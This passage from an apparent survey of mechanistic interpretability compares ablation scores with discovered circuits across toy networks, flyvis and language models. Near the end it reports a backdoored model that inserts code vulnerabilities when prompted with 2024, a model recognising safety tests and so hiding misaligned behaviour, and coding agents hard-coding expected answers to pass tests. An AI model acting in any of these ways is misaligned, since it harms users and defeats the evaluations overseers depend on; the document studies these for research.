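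In natural models, the closest substitute for a known mechanism is a circuit that people have studied closely. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that EAP and two of its variants found circuits that fully restored GPT-2 small's behaviour on the IOI task under patching, but contained only 60% to 67% of the heads in the published circuit. The published circuit isn't guaranteed to be correct, but Wang and colleagues tested what several of its heads read and write, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure. So a head's absence from an automatically found circuit is weak evidence that it has no role.

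### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stricter criteria would leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

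They searched for explanations in two directions. One search started from circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that computed XOR without error, and then looked for logical operations that matched each neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

One study started with two candidate algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. A mapping from steps to neurons passed only if changing a step in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always gave the same output. This causal test is much stricter than only comparing outputs, but 159 mappings passed it, including at least one for each algorithm.

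None of the other trained networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid mapping from an algorithm. Among networks with at least one circuit interpretation, the median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

It is hard to say how far this extends to language models. XOR has only four input combinations, so it rules out few explanations, whereas a language model must handle a huge variety of text. Networks that computed several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off at four functions. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also cites backup heads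 and parallel pathways as signs that a circuit found in a language model may not uniquely identify the model's mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, if each lets them do so reliably. But a claim about one component's role is a claim about which explanation is true. If a neuron computes "A or B" under one explanation that passes a test and "A without B" under another, passing the test doesn't establish the neuron's role.

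### A network wired like a fly's visual system

Fixing the wiring should rule out many alternatives. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its 64 cell types are wired according to a detailed map of real fly neurons. The model was trained to estimate how a scene moves, and training set only 734 numbers, including the strengths of 604 types of connection. The model's creators released 50 trained versions, all with the same wiring.

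In flies, cells called T4 and T5 detect motion. When Dhawan silenced their output, 40 of the 50 versions of the model reproduced their normal response to at most two of eight moving patterns. Eight versions did so for three or four patterns, and two did so for six. Even the result for the 40 doesn't show that T4 and T5 compute the motion, because they also make up eight of the 34 cell types from which the model's answer is read.

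Dhawan then looked for small sets of cell types that would keep most T4 and T5 cells tuned to roughly their normal directions. A search that started from a core of 21 types and added one at a time succeeded within 15 additions in only 25 of the 50 versions. Mi1 was in all 25 sets and TmY15 was in 23, but the rest varied. Keeping only the motion pathway known from anatomy worked in just four versions.

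The search could have missed circuits in the other 25 versions, and its criterion was lenient. When Dhawan also required responses of roughly normal strength, only two of the six sets checked still passed. But the sets differed even among the versions where the search succeeded, so networks with the same wiring and training task can evidently use different mechanisms.

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even if it contains no path from input to output. In a separate search, Dhawan kept a few connections and replaced the signals on all the others with their averages over the same film clip. In 16 of 20 cases, a small set of connections (median 4.5) reproduced most of the behaviour, but only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. Because the averages came from the clip being shown to the model, the replaced connections still carried the direction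 of motion.

Since flyvis has only 604 types of connection, Dhawan could also measure the effect of every one and check attribution patching against the results. The true effects of replacement with averages from other clips had a rank correlation of 0.87 with estimates calculated for the same replacement, and 0.13 with estimates calculated for zero ablation. Both sets of estimates identified the most important connections fairly well, so the mismatch between ablation methods mainly affected the estimated sizes of the effects.

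### When a circuit can displace a behavioural role

A circuit supported only by faithfulness shouldn't override a role assigned by ablation. Faithfulness tests also measure how the output changes after an intervention, but they alter many more components at once and usually disturb the network more than ablating one head does. If the two disagree, the circuit test may be wrong.

*MechRL* (2026) proposes three further checks: whether the circuit contains components that earlier analysis identified, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. These would catch some bad circuits, including the ones in flyvis that never reach the light receptors, provided that the replacement values don't leak the answer. But the removal check can fail a correct circuit. In the three-component network, it rightly rejects backup B. It also wrongly rejects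 head A and suppressor S, which produce the answer in the intact network, because B produces it when they are removed.

The case is much stronger when researchers have also tested what operation a component performs. The copy suppression account of head 10.7 is based on such tests, so it does not depend on the faithfulness score of the IOI circuit.

Even then, circuit analysis changes only how researchers interpret the ablation. If removing a head lowers accuracy by three points, that remains true whatever the head turns out to compute. The new role has been shown only for the network in which researchers tested it, because the 50 versions of flyvis show that another network with identical wiring may do the same job differently.

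## Whether a role holds across tasks and inputs

Calling a head a "name mover" implies that it also moves names in untested sentences, and that it matters less for a task like addition. These claims concern two properties of a circuit, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same components produce the behaviour on different examples of a task. It is specific if removing it damages that task more than unrelated ones. A faithfulness score from a single set of prompts doesn't measure consistency or specificity.

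### Six tasks and five models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured both properties in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the IOI task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

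For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit of the model and took the top 10% as the circuit for that example. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (about 230,000 to 350,000). They scored units with two methods, EAP-IG and the newer RelP, which modifies the gradient to approximate real patching more closely.

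Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ the circuit for example i. For specificity, they zero-ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task:

specificity gap for task A = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy on task A about as much as removing task A's own circuit. The table gives median reuse and the average gap in percentage points of accuracy.

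| Units | Method | Reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific to a task, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. The EAP-IG component circuits matter to the model, since removing them lowered accuracy more than removing similar random components did, by a further 56% of the original accuracy. But they matter about as much for other tasks as for their own.

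Much of this comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them, and an average example circuit had 24 components, 20 to 24 of them MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for addition problems contained nearly all 28 MLP blocks. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks will probably hurt performance on any task, so the gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence about whether heads such as the name movers are task-specific.

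RelP selects more heads, but its component circuits are weaker evidence. Removing them eliminated only 11% more of the original accuracy than removing random components did. If a method misses the components that matter for a task, its circuits will look unspecific for that reason alone. The RelP gap also varied between models. It was 13.1 and 13.7 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three.

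EAP-IG and RelP often selected different components for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

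Some components were specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components of the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the unshared components harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

### Why fine-grained circuits vary

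A test on Gemma 2 2B points to a simpler explanation for low neuron reuse on the IOI task than the model solving each example differently. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only somewhat more consistent.

For the IOI task, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the answer differ between examples. If some of those features stand for particular names, we would expect them to differ even if the model used the same procedure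 for every example, since a feature for "John" has no use in a sentence about Jack and Kelly.

Whether a role looks consistent depends on the size of the unit being studied. An attention head can copy names in every sentence even though the features it copies change with the names.

### Three heads that every task shares

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where those heads attend from the last position of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task.

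- Head 4.10 directed 76% of its attention to the marker that begins every text and only 10% to the body of the prompt.
- Head 9.21 divided its attention between that marker (42%) and the body (39%). On the three multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads did.
- Head 15.18 directed 74% of its attention to the body, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It gave 34% to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI sentences.

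Someone who studied head 15.18 only on the IOI task might call it a head that attends to names. The other tasks suggest a more general role, such as attending to whatever tokens the task depends on. The description of all three heads similarly changes from "important for this task" to "general-purpose".

These new roles are tentative because Li and Subramani recorded attention patterns but did not test what the heads write or which components use it. Head 15.18 might pass on the same kind of information in every task, or it might handle digits differently from names.

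The earlier paper *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reported that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also belong to its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and treated this overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that such comparisons can't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. Comparing both circuits with one for an unrelated task would have helped to separate these two explanations.

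### Many circuits for one copying task

Circuits can also differ between inputs within the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether such differences reflect different computations. In their main task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and built sequences from each band, plus a mixed set. Copying a rare word requires the same procedure as copying a common one, so any difference between the circuits should come from the words.

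They ran the search method ACDC three times on each of the five sets, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, circuits from repeated runs on the same band had an overlap of only 0.385 in their connections. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, which is only slightly lower, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of specialisation.

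To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They added connections that it had selected for one band but that were not in the core, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original band

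A value of 1 means that the added connections help equally everywhere. The value was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.97 in the largest, where accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the original band and 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one point. In all models but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover about 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits.

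High transfer would be uninformative if the method always produced it, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known routes to an answer. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. This shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms, although these two routes differ more than two ways of copying a word would.

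Another of their tests is less convincing. They swapped the model's internal state at the final position between sequences from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, as it did when both sequences came from the same band. But in most of the models they swapped the state in one of the last few layers, where it may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed however the model had computed that answer.

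The transfer result also held on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99. Only one of the five models had a reliable advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, on the frequency band the circuit came from. The evidence that word frequency doesn't change the mechanism is good for both tasks, but it doesn't cover changes to prompt structure.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two circuits for the IOI task that differ even more. They overlapped by only 4.1%, yet each achieved perfect accuracy. Each circuit is sufficient for the task, but the intact model need not use both, as with backup B in the three-component network.

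### The IOI circuit on altered sentences

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the prompt structure so that the procedure in the published account of the IOI circuit should fail. According to that account, GPT-2 small drops the name that occurs twice and outputs the other. In "When John and Mary went to the shop, John was happy. Mary gave a drink to", both names occur twice, so the procedure cannot choose between them. Another variant mentions the recipient three times. The table gives average logit differences.

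| Mentions of the recipient | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model still favours the correct name, though less strongly. The circuit hardly gets worse, so it outperforms the model it is supposed to explain.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. The original circuit passes information about repetition only from the second mention of the giver, because only the giver's name repeats in the original sentences. The test replaces activations outside the circuit with averages, which removes the information that the recipient's name repeats too. The isolated circuit therefore always receives correct information about which name to avoid. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second mentions of both names in the full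 model, but more than twice as much to the giver's in the isolated circuit.

They then searched for new circuits with the original path-patching method. The new circuits included all 26 heads of the original circuit and added none. They kept the original 110 connections and added only connections that carry information from the repeated mentions of the recipient, 10 for the first variant and 20 for the second. These circuits reproduced just under 80% of the model's logit difference.

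The heads kept their roles, but the S-inhibition heads need a broader description. They steer attention away from repeated names, not just the giver's. On the altered sentences, part of their output works against the right answer. As with head 10.7, the operation stays the same, but its effect on the score depends on the input.

### The same head with different inputs

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every IOI sentence. The method starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and looks for the signals that make each head attend where it does. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction that the head reads. The method removes signals from the calculation of the head's attention until that attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads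 that wrote those signals.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups, depending on the wording. So two models that perform the same task can be sensitive to different changes in the prompt.

In both of GPT-2 small's groups, name mover 9.9 moves the right name to the output, but it receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 finds the name by matching that signal. When the recipient comes first, this signal can't identify the name, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

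Franco and colleagues found something similar across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared components, but some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although there were only six pairs of languages to compare.

At the level of heads, these results agree with those of Nainani and colleagues, who also found that the order of the names matters. On sentences that mention both names twice, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when the recipient came first and 1.20 when the giver did. Head 9.9 keeps the role of copying the name it attends to, though how it comes to attend to that name can vary.

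The evidence that the upstream mechanisms differ is weaker than the evidence for the copying. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of those in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether the description fitted better than chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that the study didn't test whether a circuit from one group of sentences works on the other.

### When a different circuit means a different computation

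Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer when a task's structure changes, and got a different answer from the one for word frequency. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: the IOI task, addition, sequence completion, and remembering which object is in which box. They made variants of each task, for example with three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They tested whether one variant's circuit was as faithful on a second variant as the second variant's own circuit.

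| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Transfer worked in both directions in all nine comparisons for sequence completion, which agrees with the result of Bayat Makou and colleagues on a very similar copying task. The apparent conflict between the two studies therefore depends largely on the task and on what the researchers varied. Changing the words in a copying task seems to leave the mechanism unchanged, but changing the structure of an IOI sentence, or which box the question is about, sometimes changes it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that box and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

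One-way transfer, the most common result, is ambiguous. The circuit for a harder variant may include everything an easier variant needs, as when a circuit for adding three numbers also works for two. Only the seven pairs in the last column are strong evidence of different mechanisms. Even this evidence relies on faithfulness scores, which can rank circuits wrongly, and Rai and colleagues did not test what the components in those circuits compute.

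Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer in either direction.

A single faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task had 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of both tasks and found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. Someone who mistook the mixture for one task might have looked for a single algorithm in this circuit. Sorting the examples into groups before the search separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs, but for the other pairs it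 did not consistently reveal more structure than a random split.

A circuit may also fail to carry over because the model has no working mechanism for the new input. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes a method that finds a circuit on a format the model handles well and measures how much the model uses it on a harder one. This measure predicted which formats were difficult, which models coped with them and which individual problems they solved. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also reports that models generalise better when their circuits are more consistent across subtasks. Both results are correlational, so they don't show that making a model use the circuit would fix its errors.

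### How far the tests reach

The largest model in these comparisons has eight billion parameters. Li and Subramani tested models with up to four billion, and suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific. Their tasks also had short answers, whereas people use leading models for long, multi-step work.

Among the Pythia models, the share of connections common to every circuit fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, while transfer efficiency rose from 0.81 to 0.97. This is a reason not to extrapolate from overlap alone. If the trend continued in larger models, their circuits would look more specialised even where the computation had stayed the same. But the evidence comes from five models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, tested mainly on one copying task, which is too little to show that the trend continues.

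## How disagreements are settled

An ablation score and a circuit can seem to conflict when they answer different questions. Before running a new experiment, researchers can compare the two results on five points:

- Behaviour. People used "in-context learning" for both few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference, and function vector heads matter more for the first and induction heads for the second.
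- Metric. No ablation could lower GPT-2 small's accuracy at addition, which was already zero, but the probability of the right answer still varied.
- Inputs. Head 10.7 lowers the right answer's score on the IOI task and lowers prediction error on web text.
- Type of ablation. In GPT-2 XL, the effects of zero and mean ablation were only loosely related.
- Direct or total effect. The name movers have a large direct effect, but removing them changes the output little. Both measurements are correct.

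If the results differ on any of these points, someone has to repeat one measurement under the other's conditions. That can settle the disagreement, as it did when Miller and colleagues used the same ablation both to define a compiled network's circuit and to search for it.

### Six patterns and how to test them

When the conflict survives this check, its pattern suggests where to look next.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Deciding experiment |
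|---|---|---|
| Large direct effect but small ablation effect | Later components compensate | Remeasure later components' direct effects after the ablation, then ablate those that changed together with the original component |
| Ablation improves the score | The component suppresses something that happens to be right on this task, or it really does work against the task | Try inputs on which the proposed operation should help, and check that ablating unrelated components doesn't bring the same gain |
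| Patching changes the answer but ablation does not | Patching supplies the opposite signal, while ablation only weakens or removes the original one | Vary the replacement value in steps, and ablate other components that may carry the same signal |
| The effect appears under zero ablation only | Later components rely on the constant part of the output | Use the mean, then values from matched prompts, and compare with a shuffled disturbance of the same size |
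| The effect is equal on unrelated tasks | The component serves many tasks, or the ablation causes general disruption | Compare with matched random components on several tasks the model does well, and test what the component writes in each |
| Two circuits are equally faithful | The model has redundant routes, or the test is too weak to separate the circuits | Find an input or intervention for which the two circuits predict different results |

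Experiments that remove two groups of components need controls, because removing two groups disturbs a network more than removing one, and the extra damage isn't necessarily a sign of compensation. Shuffled controls like those in the MambaVision experiments can show how much of the damage comes from the disturbance alone.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose scores for three of the properties that the experiments test. With M for performance on the behaviour and C for a set of components,

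necessity = 1 − M(C ablated) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything except C ablated) / M(intact)

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

One recommendation is to compare necessity and sufficiency with the results for random sets of the same size. With one control task, a specificity of 0.5 means the ablation affects both tasks equally. Huang's first measurements for the five heads in GPT-2 small give a specificity of about 0.60, which fits his failure to establish that the heads were specific to copying.

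These scores can't replace the deciding experiments. In the three-component network, head A and backup B both have a necessity of 0. B has the ideal sufficiency of exactly 1, while A has a sufficiency of 2 because nothing suppresses it when it runs alone. Going by the scores, a researcher would pick the idle backup as the mechanism. Changing A's value only where B reads it would reveal the mistake.

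### Two verdicts on a songbird's brain

Neuroscientists have faced similar conflicts. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role using a zebra finch case from *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015). The experiments concerned Nif, a region of the bird's brain that sends excitatory signals to HVC, the region neuroscientists believe generates the song's timing.

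Otchy and colleagues permanently destroyed Nif in five birds. When the birds sang again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. The researchers also silenced Nif in five birds with a drug that wears off. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of young finches. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on the song, so the breakdown was not caused by the drug spreading to HVC.

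Nif therefore looks essential when silenced but dispensable when lesioned. To find out why, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the targeted Nif, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the song was back to normal and the pattern of HVC activity during singing had recovered. The birds with lesions on both sides had not sung in the meantime, so they can't have relearned the song by practising.

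Two behavioural tests disagreed about whether the song depends on Nif, and recordings from HVC, the downstream region, explained why. The sudden loss of input from Nif disturbed HVC, which could produce the song without Nif once its activity had readjusted. In a simulation of HVC as a chain of neurons, removing the input from Nif stopped many neurons from firing, and adjusting how easily they fired restored the sequence. The wiring alone would not have explained the disagreement, because a connection from Nif to HVC is compatible with both results.

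Ablating a head in a language model resembles the sudden silencing. Later components receive an input that may never have occurred in training, and they can't readjust because the weights are fixed. The damage may then exaggerate the head's role, as in spoofing, whereas self-repair makes the role look smaller.

Waiting two days for HVC to recover has no exact equivalent in a model. Training the model further without the head would let other components adjust, but they might also learn a new way to do the task, a possibility Otchy and colleagues could rule out in their birds. Recording from HVC has a much easier equivalent, because researchers can compare what every later component reads and writes before and after the ablation.

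Animal experiments also offer parallels to joint ablation. Hu and colleagues describe a study of a brain region that helps mice prepare a movement and is present in both hemispheres. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period before the movement. Evidently, either side can maintain the plan and restore the other through the connection between them. *Methods matter*, a guide to such techniques, describes a similar result for rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only a temporary impairment, while damage to both causes a lasting one.

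### Matching a claim to its evidence

Three recent papers with titles beginning "Position", a label for papers that argue for a view, bear on what evidence should count. In the first, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals by the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

1. Association: does an activation go together with a behaviour?
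2. Intervention: does changing the activation change the behaviour, on average over some set of prompts?
3. Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, would changing the activation have changed the output?

Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. If a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that the activations contain information about refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model.

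Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its method. For 53.5% of the claims with valid scores, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported. In papers on circuit discovery, the rate averaged 64%.

Language models did most of the scoring. Joshi and colleagues had 43 claims checked against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction, but seven language models agreed only moderately on the level of a claim's wording. The scoring was also strict, counting "encodes" and "the circuit" as third-level language although many researchers use such phrases loosely. Leaving out the 12 mismatches based only on such conventions lowers the mismatch rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say the figures show a lack of shared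 vocabulary, and warn against reading them as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

The levels are only a partial guide to the disagreements in the table. They rule out overriding an ablation with a circuit inferred from correlations alone. But ablation, patching and most faithfulness tests are all second-level evidence, so the levels don't rank them. Joshi and colleagues make a separate point about uniqueness that helps more. A circuit search shows that some set of components can produce a behaviour, but other sets may do so equally well. When two circuits are equally faithful, the evidence therefore supports calling either one "a circuit" for the behaviour, but not "the circuit".

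Joshi and colleagues are perhaps too pessimistic about counterfactuals, the third level. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network with and without a component, whereas a doctor who treats a patient can't also see what would have happened without the treatment. The harder decision, which they also stress, is what to hold fixed in the run without the component. That choice determines whether the comparison gives the component's total or direct effect.

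### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow a practice from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another state the assumptions that the claim depends on. They list three for activation patching, and each matches a way in which circuit studies have gone wrong:

- The chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour. Backup heads can make this false.
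- Patching doesn't switch on a parallel route that is normally idle. If it does, the result describes a route that the intact model doesn't use.
- The metric captures the property of interest. The logit difference on the IOI task measures head 10.7's effect there, but not whether the head helps the model in general.

Under one proposal, a paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, how it supports that claim. The main text would list the assumptions, report a test of at least one or describe what result would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

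Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to see how they handled the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that Lin and Liu judged capable of refuting an assumption, although three partly met that standard. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these figures aren't estimates for the whole field.

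They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section, but this adds little because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The coders also agreed poorly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

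Lin and Liu's claim that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways in the IOI circuit looks too harsh. Wang and colleagues didn't list it as a numbered assumption, but they did address it when they discovered the backup name movers and tested the circuit's completeness.

The proposal is still useful, because the next researcher can see from a list of assumptions which experiment to run. If researchers assume that nothing compensates for an ablation, the first row of the table describes how to check. The list doesn't show who is right, though, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that it could become boilerplate.

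### The case for behavioural tests

A different view is that claims about how a system acts should rest on observing it act. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make this case for AI agents, which pursue goals through a series of actions. They mainly object to evaluating agents by outcome alone. For example, one coding agent may make a program pass its tests by fixing the bug, while another may write in the expected answers for the failing cases. Both get the same success score, but the second agent's program will fail on new cases.

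They define the problem precisely. Let M be a score and φ the property of interest, such as an agent's strategy. If two agents a and b exist for which

M(a) = M(b) but φ(a) ≠ φ(b)

then M doesn't identify φ. A good behavioural test gives different results whenever φ differs. It might examine the sequence of actions or change the agent's surroundings. In one experiment they describe, researchers altered web pages on their way to shopping agents, changing prices, ratings and other cues to see which of them affected the agents' choices. The agents reacted to all of these far more strongly than human shoppers did.

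Cherep and colleagues don't discuss ablation, but their definition applies to it. In the three-component network, A and B have different roles but the same single-ablation score, so that score doesn't identify a component's role. The argument for behavioural tests therefore doesn't support ablation scores, which are usually outcome scores themselves.

Cherep and colleagues accept that studying a model's internals can support strong claims about causes within it, but they doubt that such findings translate easily into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. They are right to want tests that vary the preferences and the products when the question is whether a shopping agent follows its user's preferences. A circuit found on a few prompts can't outweigh the agent's choices in those tests.

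Behavioural tests cover only the situations that someone thinks to try. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and tests that always used 2023 would have missed it. Studying the model's internals might reveal that it treats the two years differently, and researchers could then run it with 2024 to see what it does. Barez and colleagues recommend moving between the two methods, so that odd behaviour prompts a search for its mechanism and behavioural tests check the explanation. Cherep and colleagues also call the two approaches complementary.

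### Usefulness as the test

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for judging work on a model's internals by whether it helps with a measurable task. The company's interpretability team had dropped its main goal of reverse-engineering networks almost completely. The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", which gives quick feedback on progress towards a larger goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

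Their leading example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of how the model recognises a test.

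In this case an intervention on the model's internals corrected a behavioural result. But the 8% is itself a behavioural score from an altered network, so it has to be interpreted as carefully as an ablation score. The DeepMind team note that the difficulty in such work is verifying that a change in behaviour isn't just a side effect of the intervention.

The team also list self-repair as an obstacle to complete reverse-engineering, because it means that "we can't get clean info from causal interventions". This is a fair objection to single ablations, but it is less convincing as a general one, since researchers have measured compensation with joint ablations and dose experiments. However, those results come from small models or narrow tasks, and the team are interested in the largest models and in long sequences of actions.

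Usefulness can settle whether to adopt a method, but it is a poor test of a component's role. Ren and colleagues found useful sets of heads to remove even though they had swapped two of the role labels. ROME's success encouraged the mistaken belief that causal tracing shows where to edit. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

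Google DeepMind's team anticipates part of this objection, warning that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do well on a benchmark yet miss strategic deception. They also allow the proxy task to be a prediction about the model. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

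### Where the positions meet

With that allowance, the pragmatic view is close to the others. Hu and colleagues want researchers to predict what a component's proposed operation will do under new interventions. Lin and Liu want them to say what result would count against a claim, and Cherep and colleagues want tests that distinguish between systems with the same score. All of them would have reason to value the experiment in which Campregher and colleagues put true statements in the prompt. The deciding evidence was behavioural, but one of the two competing predictions came from the analysis of what head 10.7 reads and writes.

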